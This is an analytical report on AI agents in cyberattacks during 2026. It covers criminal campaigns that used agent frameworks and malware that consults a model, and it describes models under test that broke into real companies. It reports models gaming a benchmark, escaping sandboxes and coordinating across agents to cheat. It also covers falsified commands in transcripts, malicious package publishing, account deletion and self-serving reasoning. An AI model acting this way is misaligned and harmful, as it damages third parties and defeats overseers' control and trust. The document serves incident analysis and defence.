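The six hours are more revealing than the thousands of credentials, since one badly protected file can hold hundreds. GTG-1002's framework took a lot of human labour to build, whereas a criminal working alone here can't have spent more than six hours on planning, building and running combined, unless some of the work was done beforehand. It may have been, since SiliconANGLE describes the playbooks as "preconfigured". The criminal could have written them for earlier attacks or got them from someone else.

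Google's wording was fairly modest. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* quotes it as "an agent-enabled mass credential harvesting campaign", while The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) credits the agents themselves. Google said in the same report that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. A suspected Chinese espionage group had tried, without success, to build a system for automated early intrusion work with Google's own model, Gemini.

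The two findings are compatible if a fully autonomous pipeline has to include the first break-in. Both also reflect what was known at the time. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by mid-November Google had found exploit_agent, which attacked patched flaws without human input.

### Unit 42's cases

One case can't show whether this division of labour is common. Unit 42's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) compares a series of campaigns in which attackers used agents. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Unit 42 tracked more than ten of these campaigns between July and September 2026. The targets were in government, logistics, hospitality, manufacturing, agriculture and education.

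In every campaign, the attackers first planted a web shell through a vulnerable web application, then handed over to an agent. By contrast, GTG-10007's operators tended to arrive after an automated workflow had found a way in.

People also set the objective and made the strategic decisions, such as telling the agent to go after the payment system. The agent explored the network, collected passwords, gained higher access rights and moved from machine to machine. The intrusion was level 4 within a task and level 2 overall, the same as GTG-50014.

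An operator's instructions don't normally appear in a victim's network, but Unit 42 may have seen some of them in the agents' own notes. In more than half of the campaigns, the scripts contained visible reasoning about what the agent was doing and why. A note that restates the task reveals some of the operator's instructions, but only those the agent wrote down.

#### Tempo

Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. The agent was about 17 times faster. But if Unit 42 used speed to decide who was in control, that method produced some of the difference. The comparison is more convincing if the investigators identified the agent by the style of its scripts. In every campaign, the agents' scripts had section headings and overly detailed comments.

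Whole campaigns moved much more slowly than the 1.4-second figure suggests. One agent ran about 800 different commands during 140 minutes of activity spread over two days, or roughly one every ten seconds. Another campaign ran more than 8,000 commands in 12 days; at 1.4 seconds each, 8,000 would take just over three hours.

Some of the remaining time must have gone on slow commands, because a median doesn't show how long the longest gaps were. The rest could have been nights, broken connections, or time the operator spent deciding what to do next. So an agent can work at machine speed while its operator sets the pace of the overall campaign.

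#### Mistakes and recoveries

The agents often failed but frequently recovered. One tried five ways in a row to gain higher access rights. When ready-made attack programs didn't work, it built one on the victim's machine. In the cloud systems of a US hospitality and gaming company, an agent was blocked from getting a set of credentials one way, so it used a newer method to get them. It then listed 20 kinds of cloud service in eight regions and immediately targeted payment and financial data.

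A script could do parts of this. Many tools try an older method and then a newer one, and any programmer can write a search for the word "payment". The whole sequence is much harder to explain as the work of a script, because the script's author would have had to foresee each obstacle and what lay behind it.

Some of the agents' work was excessive. In one campaign, an agent reached a Windows server with stolen credentials, started planting web shells within two minutes, and put them in more than 40 places over the next 26 minutes. An intruder needs only a few to get back in, and each extra one is something else for the victim to find. The episode is also weak evidence of speed, because a script could easily beat the rate of about one location every 39 seconds, and a quick person could probably match it.

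The agents mostly used familiar, publicly available tools, much like the attackers in Anthropic's cases. Unit 42 found that the agents also wrote new attack code for each victim, which makes it harder to link an attack to a known group. Traces that strongly suggest an agent was present can therefore do little to identify who was using it.

#### The ten-hour ransom attack

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026), which Unit 42 published in September, describes a ransom attack on a company whose network the attacker breached in less than ten hours. Unusually, some of the information came from the attacker, who told Unit 42 during the negotiations that the attack had used frontier models and agent frameworks built for hacking.

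An extortionist has an obvious reason to sound powerful, so this claim needs supporting evidence. Unit 42's investigators saw several frontier AI agents being called in parallel, structured files used to pass information between agents and sessions, and scripts that they were highly confident a model had written. Each sign has other explanations, but together with the attacker's statement they make a strong case that agents did much of the work. AI companies may also have logs of the calls to these agents, including the attacker's instructions.

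The agents mapped the company's systems, searched its source code, took credentials with the highest access rights and obtained master keys to its cloud AI systems. They used more than 50 of the techniques in ATT&CK, though GTG-1002 shows that this count is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. The agents stood out for how quickly they could try something, assess the result and plan again, but Cruz and colleagues found no new zero-day and no exceptional skill.

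They estimate that human operators would normally need around two weeks for an effort this size. If that means ten working days of eight hours, the agents were about eight times faster. But professional testers usually have to avoid damaging their client's systems and write up what they find, so comparing the agents with them probably overstates the agents' speed advantage over human criminals.

The attacker told these agents to write a report on the company's security, and they left behind 80 pages covering dozens of weaknesses they had exploited. This instruction shows that the attacker was still giving orders, including for work that the theft didn't require. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, says the agents "helped" the attacker, which seems about right for the campaign as a whole, even if nobody approved the individual steps.

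### Ready-made frameworks

The criminal in the six-hour case assembled a framework for that attack, but other attackers use frameworks that someone else built. Google's *ARTEX and Friends*, published on 30 October 2026, describes intruders who used ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks against real organisations. In early September, Google was still describing advanced attackers as only starting to adopt agents, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*.

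In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an earlier case in which a suspected Chinese group had used two frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike kept a lasting record of the target's systems, which the agent used to decide which scanning tool to run next. Strix looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real. Google inferred that such systems could search for targets' weaknesses with little human oversight, but its example covers only reconnaissance and testing, not a completed theft.

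By November the list included Cairn, an open-source framework. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers using Cairn to breach organisations in those sectors. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) calls ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI key tools for attackers.

A ready-made framework mainly reduces the work people do before an attack. An attacker only has to install it, give it access to a model and name a target. Whether the agents then stop for approval depends on the framework and its settings. Penetration testers have good reason to want such stops, to keep the agents within the agreed scope. Traces of a framework in a network therefore don't show how autonomously the agents worked. They also don't prove a crime until the investigator has ruled out an authorised test.

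#### A break-in at an internet provider

Microsoft's *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes one such intrusion, at an internet provider that Microsoft doesn't name. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), the intruder was searching subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers about seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered. The intruder put web shells on three more servers within 13 minutes. Collecting data, spreading and setting up connections overlapped.

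When database logins failed, the intruder tried again with different accounts, service names and routes. Direct connections to the outside also failed, so the intruder found a server with better access and built an internal relay through it within minutes.

During the attack, the intruder changed a program for reading results so that it could handle capital letters, spacing and multiple addresses. This is particularly good evidence that a model or a programmer was at work. A script could hardly have made this change by itself, because an author who foresaw the bug would have fixed it beforehand.

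Microsoft connected the attack to CyberStrikeAI, the framework with 44 agents in TrendAI's study, because the breached machines were communicating with an address that hosted the framework's control page. The attacker later replaced CyberStrikeAI with a modified version of ARTEX. ThreatBook, which had acquired CyberStrikeAI, discontinued the open-source tool in late November because attackers were abusing it, but this attacker evidently found a substitute easily.

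Microsoft has seen the same habits in seven more intrusions, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). The victims include a government body, a national rail operator and two universities. One attacker could be behind all the intrusions, or several could be using the same framework and leaving similar traces.

### Malware that consults a model

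In all of these cases, agents worked through a network. Some attackers instead build a connection to a model into the malware. PROMPTSPY, a hidden program for controlling Android phones, is a well-documented example. The security company ESET discovered it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes how it works.

PROMPTSPY converts the phone's screen into a text description of the buttons and their positions, then sends it to Gemini with a goal. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and where on the screen to perform it. The malware then simulates that touch. A model is useful because a button may be in a different place on another phone, or labelled in another language, and a script with fixed positions would miss it.

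Early reports described PROMPTSPY using the model only to pin itself in the list of recent apps so that it kept running. Google found that a separate part of the program supplied the model's goal, and concluded that the developers probably meant the model to handle many kinds of tasks.

Google writes that malware of this kind can act "devoid of human supervision". That is a fair description of how PROMPTSPY taps and swipes on a phone. If it made 300 taps and swipes with nobody watching, it would have performed 100 percent of the actions. But that count leaves out the decisions about whose phone to attack and what to do with the information on it. PROMPTSPY's operators can also restart it remotely on an idle phone and change the servers and API keys it uses.

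Suppose the dental thief gets a program like PROMPTSPY onto the receptionist's phone. The program might find the booking app and open the right page on its own. But the thief would still have picked the receptionist, and would still have to decide whether the appointments were a useful route to the patient files. A model has autonomy over a campaign when it makes choices like these, along with the many smaller ones involved in getting from one machine to the next. PROMPTSPY's model is given a screen and a goal, which may not reveal that there is a campaign.

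Older malware such as Shamoon and Industroyer2 could also act alone, but interpreting an unfamiliar screen is new. Google describes two other programs, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, that request code from Gemini while they run to disguise themselves. By contrast, a model seems to have written parts of LONGSTREAM in advance, including 32 pointless checks of whether the computer is on daylight saving time. LONGSTREAM may look just as strange to an investigator, but using AI to write code in advance is only assistance (level 1).

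### Actions without approvals

An operator's approval happens on the operator's own screen. The victim's network records only that the agent carried on.

An investigator at the dental chain might see that an agent found the patient database at 2:10 a.m. and started copying it at 2:21. The thief may have spent those 11 minutes reading a summary and approving the theft, but may equally have been asleep while slow servers at the AI company or an attack on another victim delayed the agent.

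A long, unbroken run of steps 1.4 seconds apart is more informative. Nobody can read a result and approve the next step that quickly, so a person can't have approved each step individually. Someone could still have approved the whole run beforehand, or been watching and ready to stop it. Network evidence can therefore help show that a person wasn't choosing each command, but it does little to distinguish gated autonomy from unattended operation.

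The 13 minutes at the internet provider leave the same doubt, because a person could easily have made a decision or two in that time. In one of Anthropic's examples from the GTG-1002 campaign, an operator spent only two to ten minutes on a sequence that included a break-in. Microsoft says that AI assisted parts of the attack but does not call it fully autonomous. It adds that the link to CyberStrikeAI doesn't show "how work was divided between the operator and AI capabilities".

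Evidence from a breached network therefore supports the conclusion that an attack ran at machine speed much more strongly than the conclusion that no human was involved. To determine whether a human was involved, investigators need records from the attacker's side, which the victim's own systems may occasionally hold. SiliconANGLE reports that UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, is suspected of running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor the prompts. If any of those prompts survived, the victim would have the only copy outside the group. In the Hugging Face breach, the laboratory testing the models had the attacker-side records.

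## Intrusions by models under test that nobody ordered

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a break-in that an autonomous AI agent system drove "end to end". Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from but didn't know who was behind the agents or which model they used. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. They had been taking a cybersecurity test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

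By late September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. No criminal or spy took part, but these cases help settle whether a person approved any of the steps, which is hard to tell from a breached network. A laboratory has its instructions to the model, the model's actions and usually its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. If that record shows no human involvement between the launch of the test and the break-in, the model carried out the intrusion without a person directing its steps.

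### The test OpenAI was running

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could hack. ExploitGym gives an agent a piece of software with a specified flaw. The agent has to exploit the flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got in. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The other was a research model of similar size that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both models ran with reduced safeguards and without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in OpenAI's products, because the company wanted to see the most they could do.

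The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and expected each to work alone. Some had impossible tasks because the flaw specified in the task could not be exploited. These agents started looking for ways to cheat. They got out of the test environment and onto the internet, and about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files with one another.

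Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could have submitted correct ones. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scoring software to check whether each flag came from a genuine break-in. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scoring worked, because it seemed a likely place to find records of earlier runs. About 700 agents joined the attack.

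The agents also organised themselves. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all that agents sent while it was active. METR picked 30 agents' runs at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks.

Nobody designed the division of labour among these agents, whereas the GTG-1002 spies had to build a framework to divide up their agents' work. However, OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

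### What the agents reached

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions spanning about four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems. Over the whole period, they averaged one action every 22 seconds, close to the median gap of 23.9 seconds that Unit 42 measured for human intruders. The average pace of a whole campaign is therefore a poor guide to whether people or agents ran it.

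The count is also incomplete. It averages only about 25 actions for each of the 700 agents, but METR describes the individual transcripts as extremely long, so most of what the agents did must have happened where Hugging Face couldn't see it.

Most of the recovered actions failed (Fortune, 2026). But the agents went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data and collected credentials for the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging service.

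Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with public models and datasets or with the software it distributes. OpenAI later reported that agents had used public datasets on the site to store stolen data, so Hugging Face's finding presumably refers to other people's datasets. The agents also proposed a change to one private code repository, but the change never reached the live service.

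Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. Carreira thought they were mapping out what they could do rather than trying to break things. But they also took over an application that somebody else was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used it as a base for the attack.

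### How far to trust the laboratory's record

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. None of the criminal campaigns in Anthropic's reports has had nearly as much outside scrutiny. But OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine and could remove confidential details. The investigators also had so much material that they had to use AI agents to read much of it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

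The agents had also falsified some of the record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring software, not people. METR couldn't rule out having missed better-hidden cases.

This doesn't undermine the finding that nobody ordered the attack, which rests on OpenAI's instructions and tens of thousands of messages as well as the commands. But a laboratory's record may be incomplete if the agents can tamper with it. Criminals' agents might also tamper with an attack framework's logs, and an investigator who found those logs on an exposed server would have much less to compare them with.

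### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's incidents were smaller, and each run involved only one copy of Claude. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. In September it reported a fourth, which had happened in January. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several laboratories.

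Each exercise was a game of capture the flag, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions didn't specify which systems were out of bounds. They told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

In a test exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without success, then found a real company with almost the same name. In its chain of thought, it described the website and its users as real, but it assumed they were part of the exercise because it could reach them from the exercise network. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read private data and deleted an account. The same company was mistaken for the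 target in three other runs of the exercise.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried seven more times. It also got into an outside organisation's machine, which it treated as part of the exercise. There it gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's personal information.

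A third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, lost its target when the test shut that machine down after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and ran many checks to find out whether what it saw was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. It then broke into neighbouring machines, which it took for other contestants' targets, and downloaded files.

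When this model noticed a real company's name, it called the company out of bounds and stopped. That may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run many times from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays.

The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which had to hack a fictional company. It learned that one of the company's users regularly installed software whose name nobody had registered on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. So it published a malicious program there under that name. Along the way it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account.

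Fifteen outside systems installed the program within an hour, before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that check new software for this kind of attack. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. During the run, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation.

#### Whether the models believed it

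In July, Anthropic said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about its own beliefs.

Anthropic later showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. These copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model seemed to interpret the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue the task.

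Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model's output then mentioned more often that the systems might be real, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only a plain statement that the server was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the program there, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

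Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, so evidence of this made no difference. But when Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model did anything to the company's system fell from about 69 to 23 percent, and most of the remaining activity was only reading.

These experiments are also relevant to deliberate misuse. A model that explains away evidence contradicting its instructions will be easier to deceive, as the GTG-1002 spies deceived Claude, and attackers won't have to keep their cover story consistent.

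#### How rare the incidents were

The three incidents Anthropic reported in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious except the January case. We can't infer from these figures how often Claude attacks outsiders when it gets the chance, because in most of those runs it may never have reached the internet or run out of legitimate things to try.

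Anthropic simulated such conditions with an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time.

In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had connected the model deliberately, so its access didn't result from a faulty set-up.

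### The incidents at Google and Meta

Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026, also during a capture-the-flag exercise run by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the task was to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In one case the model guessed passwords until one worked. In the other two it found credentials in a public repository.

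Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said the model had entered websites "it thought were part of the test" (Kitson, 2026, *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*). It stopped once it identified the companies as real. It reportedly took no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

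Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed company and changed its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*. Irregular had connected the model to the internet by mistake, a Meta spokesperson said, and the model had then exploited a security flaw (CNN, quoted in Willison, 2026). IBM reports that Irregular said the incident involved neither an escape from the test environment nor a sophisticated attack. Meta did not explain in its statement what environment the model took itself to be in. It promised Fortune (2026) a full account after its investigation.

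Irregular told Sabin that the same problems on its side caused the incidents at Google and other laboratories. The cases from Anthropic, Google and Meta therefore largely reflect one company's mistakes, so they aren't independent evidence of how often models end up attacking strangers. They are better evidence that the behaviour isn't limited to one developer's models. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes OpenAI's case, in which the agent found its own way onto the internet, from Anthropic's and Meta's, in which configuration errors had connected the models.

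### Who chose the victims

The models did all the work in these intrusions, whether measured by actions or working time, so counting human decisions is more informative. OpenAI's staff chose the benchmark, removed safeguards, supplied the computing power for tens of thousands of agents, and resumed testing on 7 July after agents had already taken over an internal service. None of these decisions was about Hugging Face, whereas GTG-1002's operators made perhaps four to six decisions about each victim.

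The attack on Hugging Face was therefore level 4 (unattended operation) from choosing the target to taking data. The same is broadly true of the other incidents, though the models ended up attacking their victims in different ways. The table leaves out Meta's case, about which less is known.

| Model | Why it attacked that victim | What ended the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two models | Hugging Face might hold clues about the scoring | Hugging Face cut off access |
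| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company's name was almost the same as the target's | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | The model could reach the machine and took it for part of the exercise | The run used up its budget |
| Anthropic's research model | The machines were close to its lost target on the network | The model recognised a real company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The victims had installed its malicious program | The session ran out of time |
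| Gemini | A real company had the same name as the target | The model recognised that the companies were real |

Only OpenAI's agents chose a company they recognised as outside their task. METR found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents cheat. The Opus 4.7 and Gemini cases are weaker evidence that models can choose victims, because those models mistook their victims for their assigned targets.

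The people running the tests did not step in to end the intrusion in any of the cases in the table. They didn't know there was anything to supervise, whereas criminals who let agents run unattended usually do so to save time. At least one model might have stopped earlier if it had been able to. When Anthropic replayed its research model's run with a working command for giving up, the model always used it within four actions of discovering that its target was gone.

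Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* objects that the break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests wouldn't have happened without prompting. That is true, since people had told each model to hack something. "Autonomous" fairly describes how the models chose their steps and, at Hugging Face, their victim, but it is misleading if it suggests that they had their own purposes. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its four incidents, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a passing score.

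### What attackers could obtain

One reason to treat these incidents as a warning about attackers is that they bear on a question the GTG-1002 campaign left open, whether the model needed human approval. At Hugging Face, the agents got through every stage up to taking data without anyone approving their actions or sorting real findings from false ones, even though most of their actions failed. Human review therefore seems optional for attackers, at least for spreading through a network.

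In its lessons from the incident, OpenAI's report warns that attackers may adopt "autonomous offensive agent collectives". Attackers wouldn't need a model that attacks strangers without orders, because they could give the order themselves. So it is only mildly reassuring that Anthropic's newer models went outside the permitted systems less often. That result concerns what the models do unasked, and a model can become more restrained while also becoming better at hacking.

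The objection is that a laboratory test bears little resemblance to a crime. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of Sophos calls the Hugging Face breach "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that familiar security measures still determine the outcome.

Attackers would also find it hard to match these resources. The research model that did most of the work was never on sale, and OpenAI has since shut it down. Few criminals could pay for tens of thousands of agents. METR used about $400,000 in computing credits just to analyse what the agents had done. Criminals could steal access to models instead, as some already do, but activity on that scale would be hard to hide from the AI company whose models they used.

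OpenAI's agents had no reason to avoid detection, since being caught would have no consequences for them. They left thousands of traces and lost their access after about two and a half days. That would be a failure for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year, but it might be enough time for an extortionist. The attacker in Unit 42's ransom case needed less than ten hours.

The agents also didn't have to make money. A computer can check whether a flag is correct, but somebody has to judge what a stolen file is worth and negotiate with the victim. The agents' record on judgement isn't encouraging, since hundreds of them spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist. An operator paying for the computing would have wanted to notice that early. Supervising agents may therefore be worthwhile for an attacker even when they can break in alone.

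GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack gives a better idea of what a commercial model could do for a criminal who got around its safeguards. Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, according to a summary by one of the three investigators (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). One Sol agent repeated a break-in technique the research model had already used and ran code on a Hugging Face machine, but the system blocked its attempts to get wider access. Other Sol agents used credentials shared by the research model's agents to read small amounts of private data.

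These modest results don't show the limit of what Sol could have done, because its agents joined an attack that another model was already leading. The incidents at Google and Anthropic may be closer to what an ordinary criminal could expect from a model. Gemini needed only a guessed password or publicly exposed credentials, and Opus 4.7 was working alone when it broke into a real company and deleted a user's account.

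## How the operations were discovered

OpenAI's agents left thousands of traces at Hugging Face but had access for a weekend before anyone cut them off. Most of the criminals and spies in the other cases also had time to take something. The table compares how eleven operations were discovered. A blank cell means that the company's report, or the press coverage of it, doesn't include this information.

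| Operation | Who noticed first | What gave it away | How long it had run | What the intruders had taken | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Sustained activity | | Data from a handful of about 30 targets | Bans, notices to victims and authorities, better classifiers |
| GTG-20006 | Anthropic or Microsoft | | | Over 300,000 national identity records, mail from at least eight organisations | Disruption, technical indicators published |
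| GTG-50014 | Anthropic | | About three weeks on one stolen key | Over a terabyte from one company, among other thefts | Bans, contact with authorities and victims |
| GTG-10007 | Anthropic | | At least a month | Student data, citizens' names and addresses | Bans, extra monitoring |
| GTG-50020 | Anthropic | | About four days against AI companies | 26 gigabytes from one victim, AI companies' API keys | Disruption, attacker's internet addresses published |
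| GTG-50029 | Anthropic | | A month on stolen keys | 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, a mailbox of 15,000 messages | Disruption, attacker's internet addresses published |
| Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | Several security signals that an AI system connected | About two and a half days | Credentials, four private code repositories, some private data | Access cut off, credentials replaced, police informed |
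| Anthropic's test incidents | Anthropic | A search of old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure | Runs already over | Email addresses and other private data | Wider search of transcripts, two reports |
| exploit_agent | Google | A server left open | | Victims' data, mainly from French websites | Google published its findings |
| Mexican government | Gambit Security | The attacker's own records | About seven weeks | 150 gigabytes, according to Gambit | Anthropic banned the accounts |
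| FortiGate | Amazon | A server left open | 38 days | Settings and passwords from over 600 firewalls | Amazon published its findings |

Eight of the table's 55 cells are blank. Five are blank because Anthropic does not say how any of the five groups in its September 2026 report was discovered. The other three are missing durations. Several of the durations listed cover only part of an operation, such as the time an attacker spent on one stolen key. Only the Hugging Face, Mexican and FortiGate cases have a start and an end for the whole intrusion.

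### Misuse that an AI company noticed

Anthropic's only explanation of how it caught GTG-1002 is that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. The operators had made each task look harmless, so the persistence of the requests probably exposed them more than the content of any one request. The group's reliance on agents may therefore have helped Anthropic find it, since a human operator typing every command would have sent far fewer requests and might have gone unnoticed for longer.

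Anthropic says it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 but doesn't say when it began. Claude kept track of the work across sessions spanning several days, so the campaign had been running for at least that long. By the time Anthropic detected the campaign, the group had broken into a handful of organisations, and Anthropic suspects the group had handed some of its access to other teams.

The investigation that followed took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, so the group may have kept working through accounts Anthropic hadn't found yet. Anthropic doesn't say whether the group stole anything during those ten days. The public learned of the campaign about two months after Anthropic detected it.

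For the five later groups, Anthropic says only that its threat intelligence team "identified and disrupted" them. It may be withholding the details so that attackers can't learn how to avoid its detectors. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was alerted by a classifier, a customer complaining about a strange bill, or a government. The table lists Anthropic as having noticed these groups, but it could also have "identified" them after someone else's warning.

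#### Stolen keys

Three of the five groups used API keys that belonged to other people. According to Anthropic, an attacker can sell a stolen key, use it for free computing, or hide behind it, because the activity appears under the key owner's name. GTG-50029, the lone activist, built a tool that found exposed keys and switched between them, so the activist's requests blended in with those of real customers. The campaign ran for a month entirely on such keys.

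The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates in GTG-50014 stole AI keys from several victims. One attacker then used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to keep attacking a nonprofit that had already suffered a breach.

The roughly three weeks in the GTG-50014 case are stronger evidence of slow detection than the activist's month. One key kept working throughout those three weeks without its owner or Anthropic shutting it off, whereas the activist rotated keys, so no single key had to last long. Anthropic doesn't say what ended the use of the GTG-50014 key. If the owner replaced it for an unrelated reason, Anthropic might have taken even longer to notice.

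### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face noticed the intruder before OpenAI did. It uses language models to separate real threats from routine activity in its security data, and says a combination of signals from this system revealed the break-in. Each signal was probably hard to interpret on its own. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes how the agents sent and received commands entirely through public services, so their traffic did not go to a suspicious private server.

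OpenAI later reconstructed the attack almost to the minute. The agents first extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's machines at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Twenty-six minutes later, they had posted working credentials to their shared message board. They downloaded the private source code early Monday, about 44 hours after the first extraction. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, according to its technical report, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

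No realistic response would have prevented the loss of the first credentials, but cutting off the agents on Sunday would probably have protected Hugging Face's source code. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests its weekend response had been slower.

In the analysis afterwards, Hugging Face first asked commercial AI models to read through the attackers' commands, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which it says let it do in hours what would usually take days.

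#### How OpenAI made the connection

The day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool reported unusual activity in the company's research systems. Agents in later test runs were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. Some of these agents, which ran on a different model, had found keys that the earlier agents had left behind. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken full control of one of the underlying machines.

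OpenAI connected its models to the breach on 20 July, after it and Hugging Face had each held part of the evidence for days. OpenAI staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved in someone else's online storage account, and warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intruder. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

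The attack was linked to OpenAI nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face and a week after they lost access. This depended on luck, since later agents first had to set off an alarm at OpenAI. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI by itself, but it had already reported the attack to law enforcement (the FBI, according to The Decoder) as the work of an unknown intruder.

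#### The warnings OpenAI already had

The Decoder counted at least a week between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. The gap now looks much longer, because agents in OpenAI's training runs had already reached the internet without permission by 26 May, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet when they weren't supposed to.

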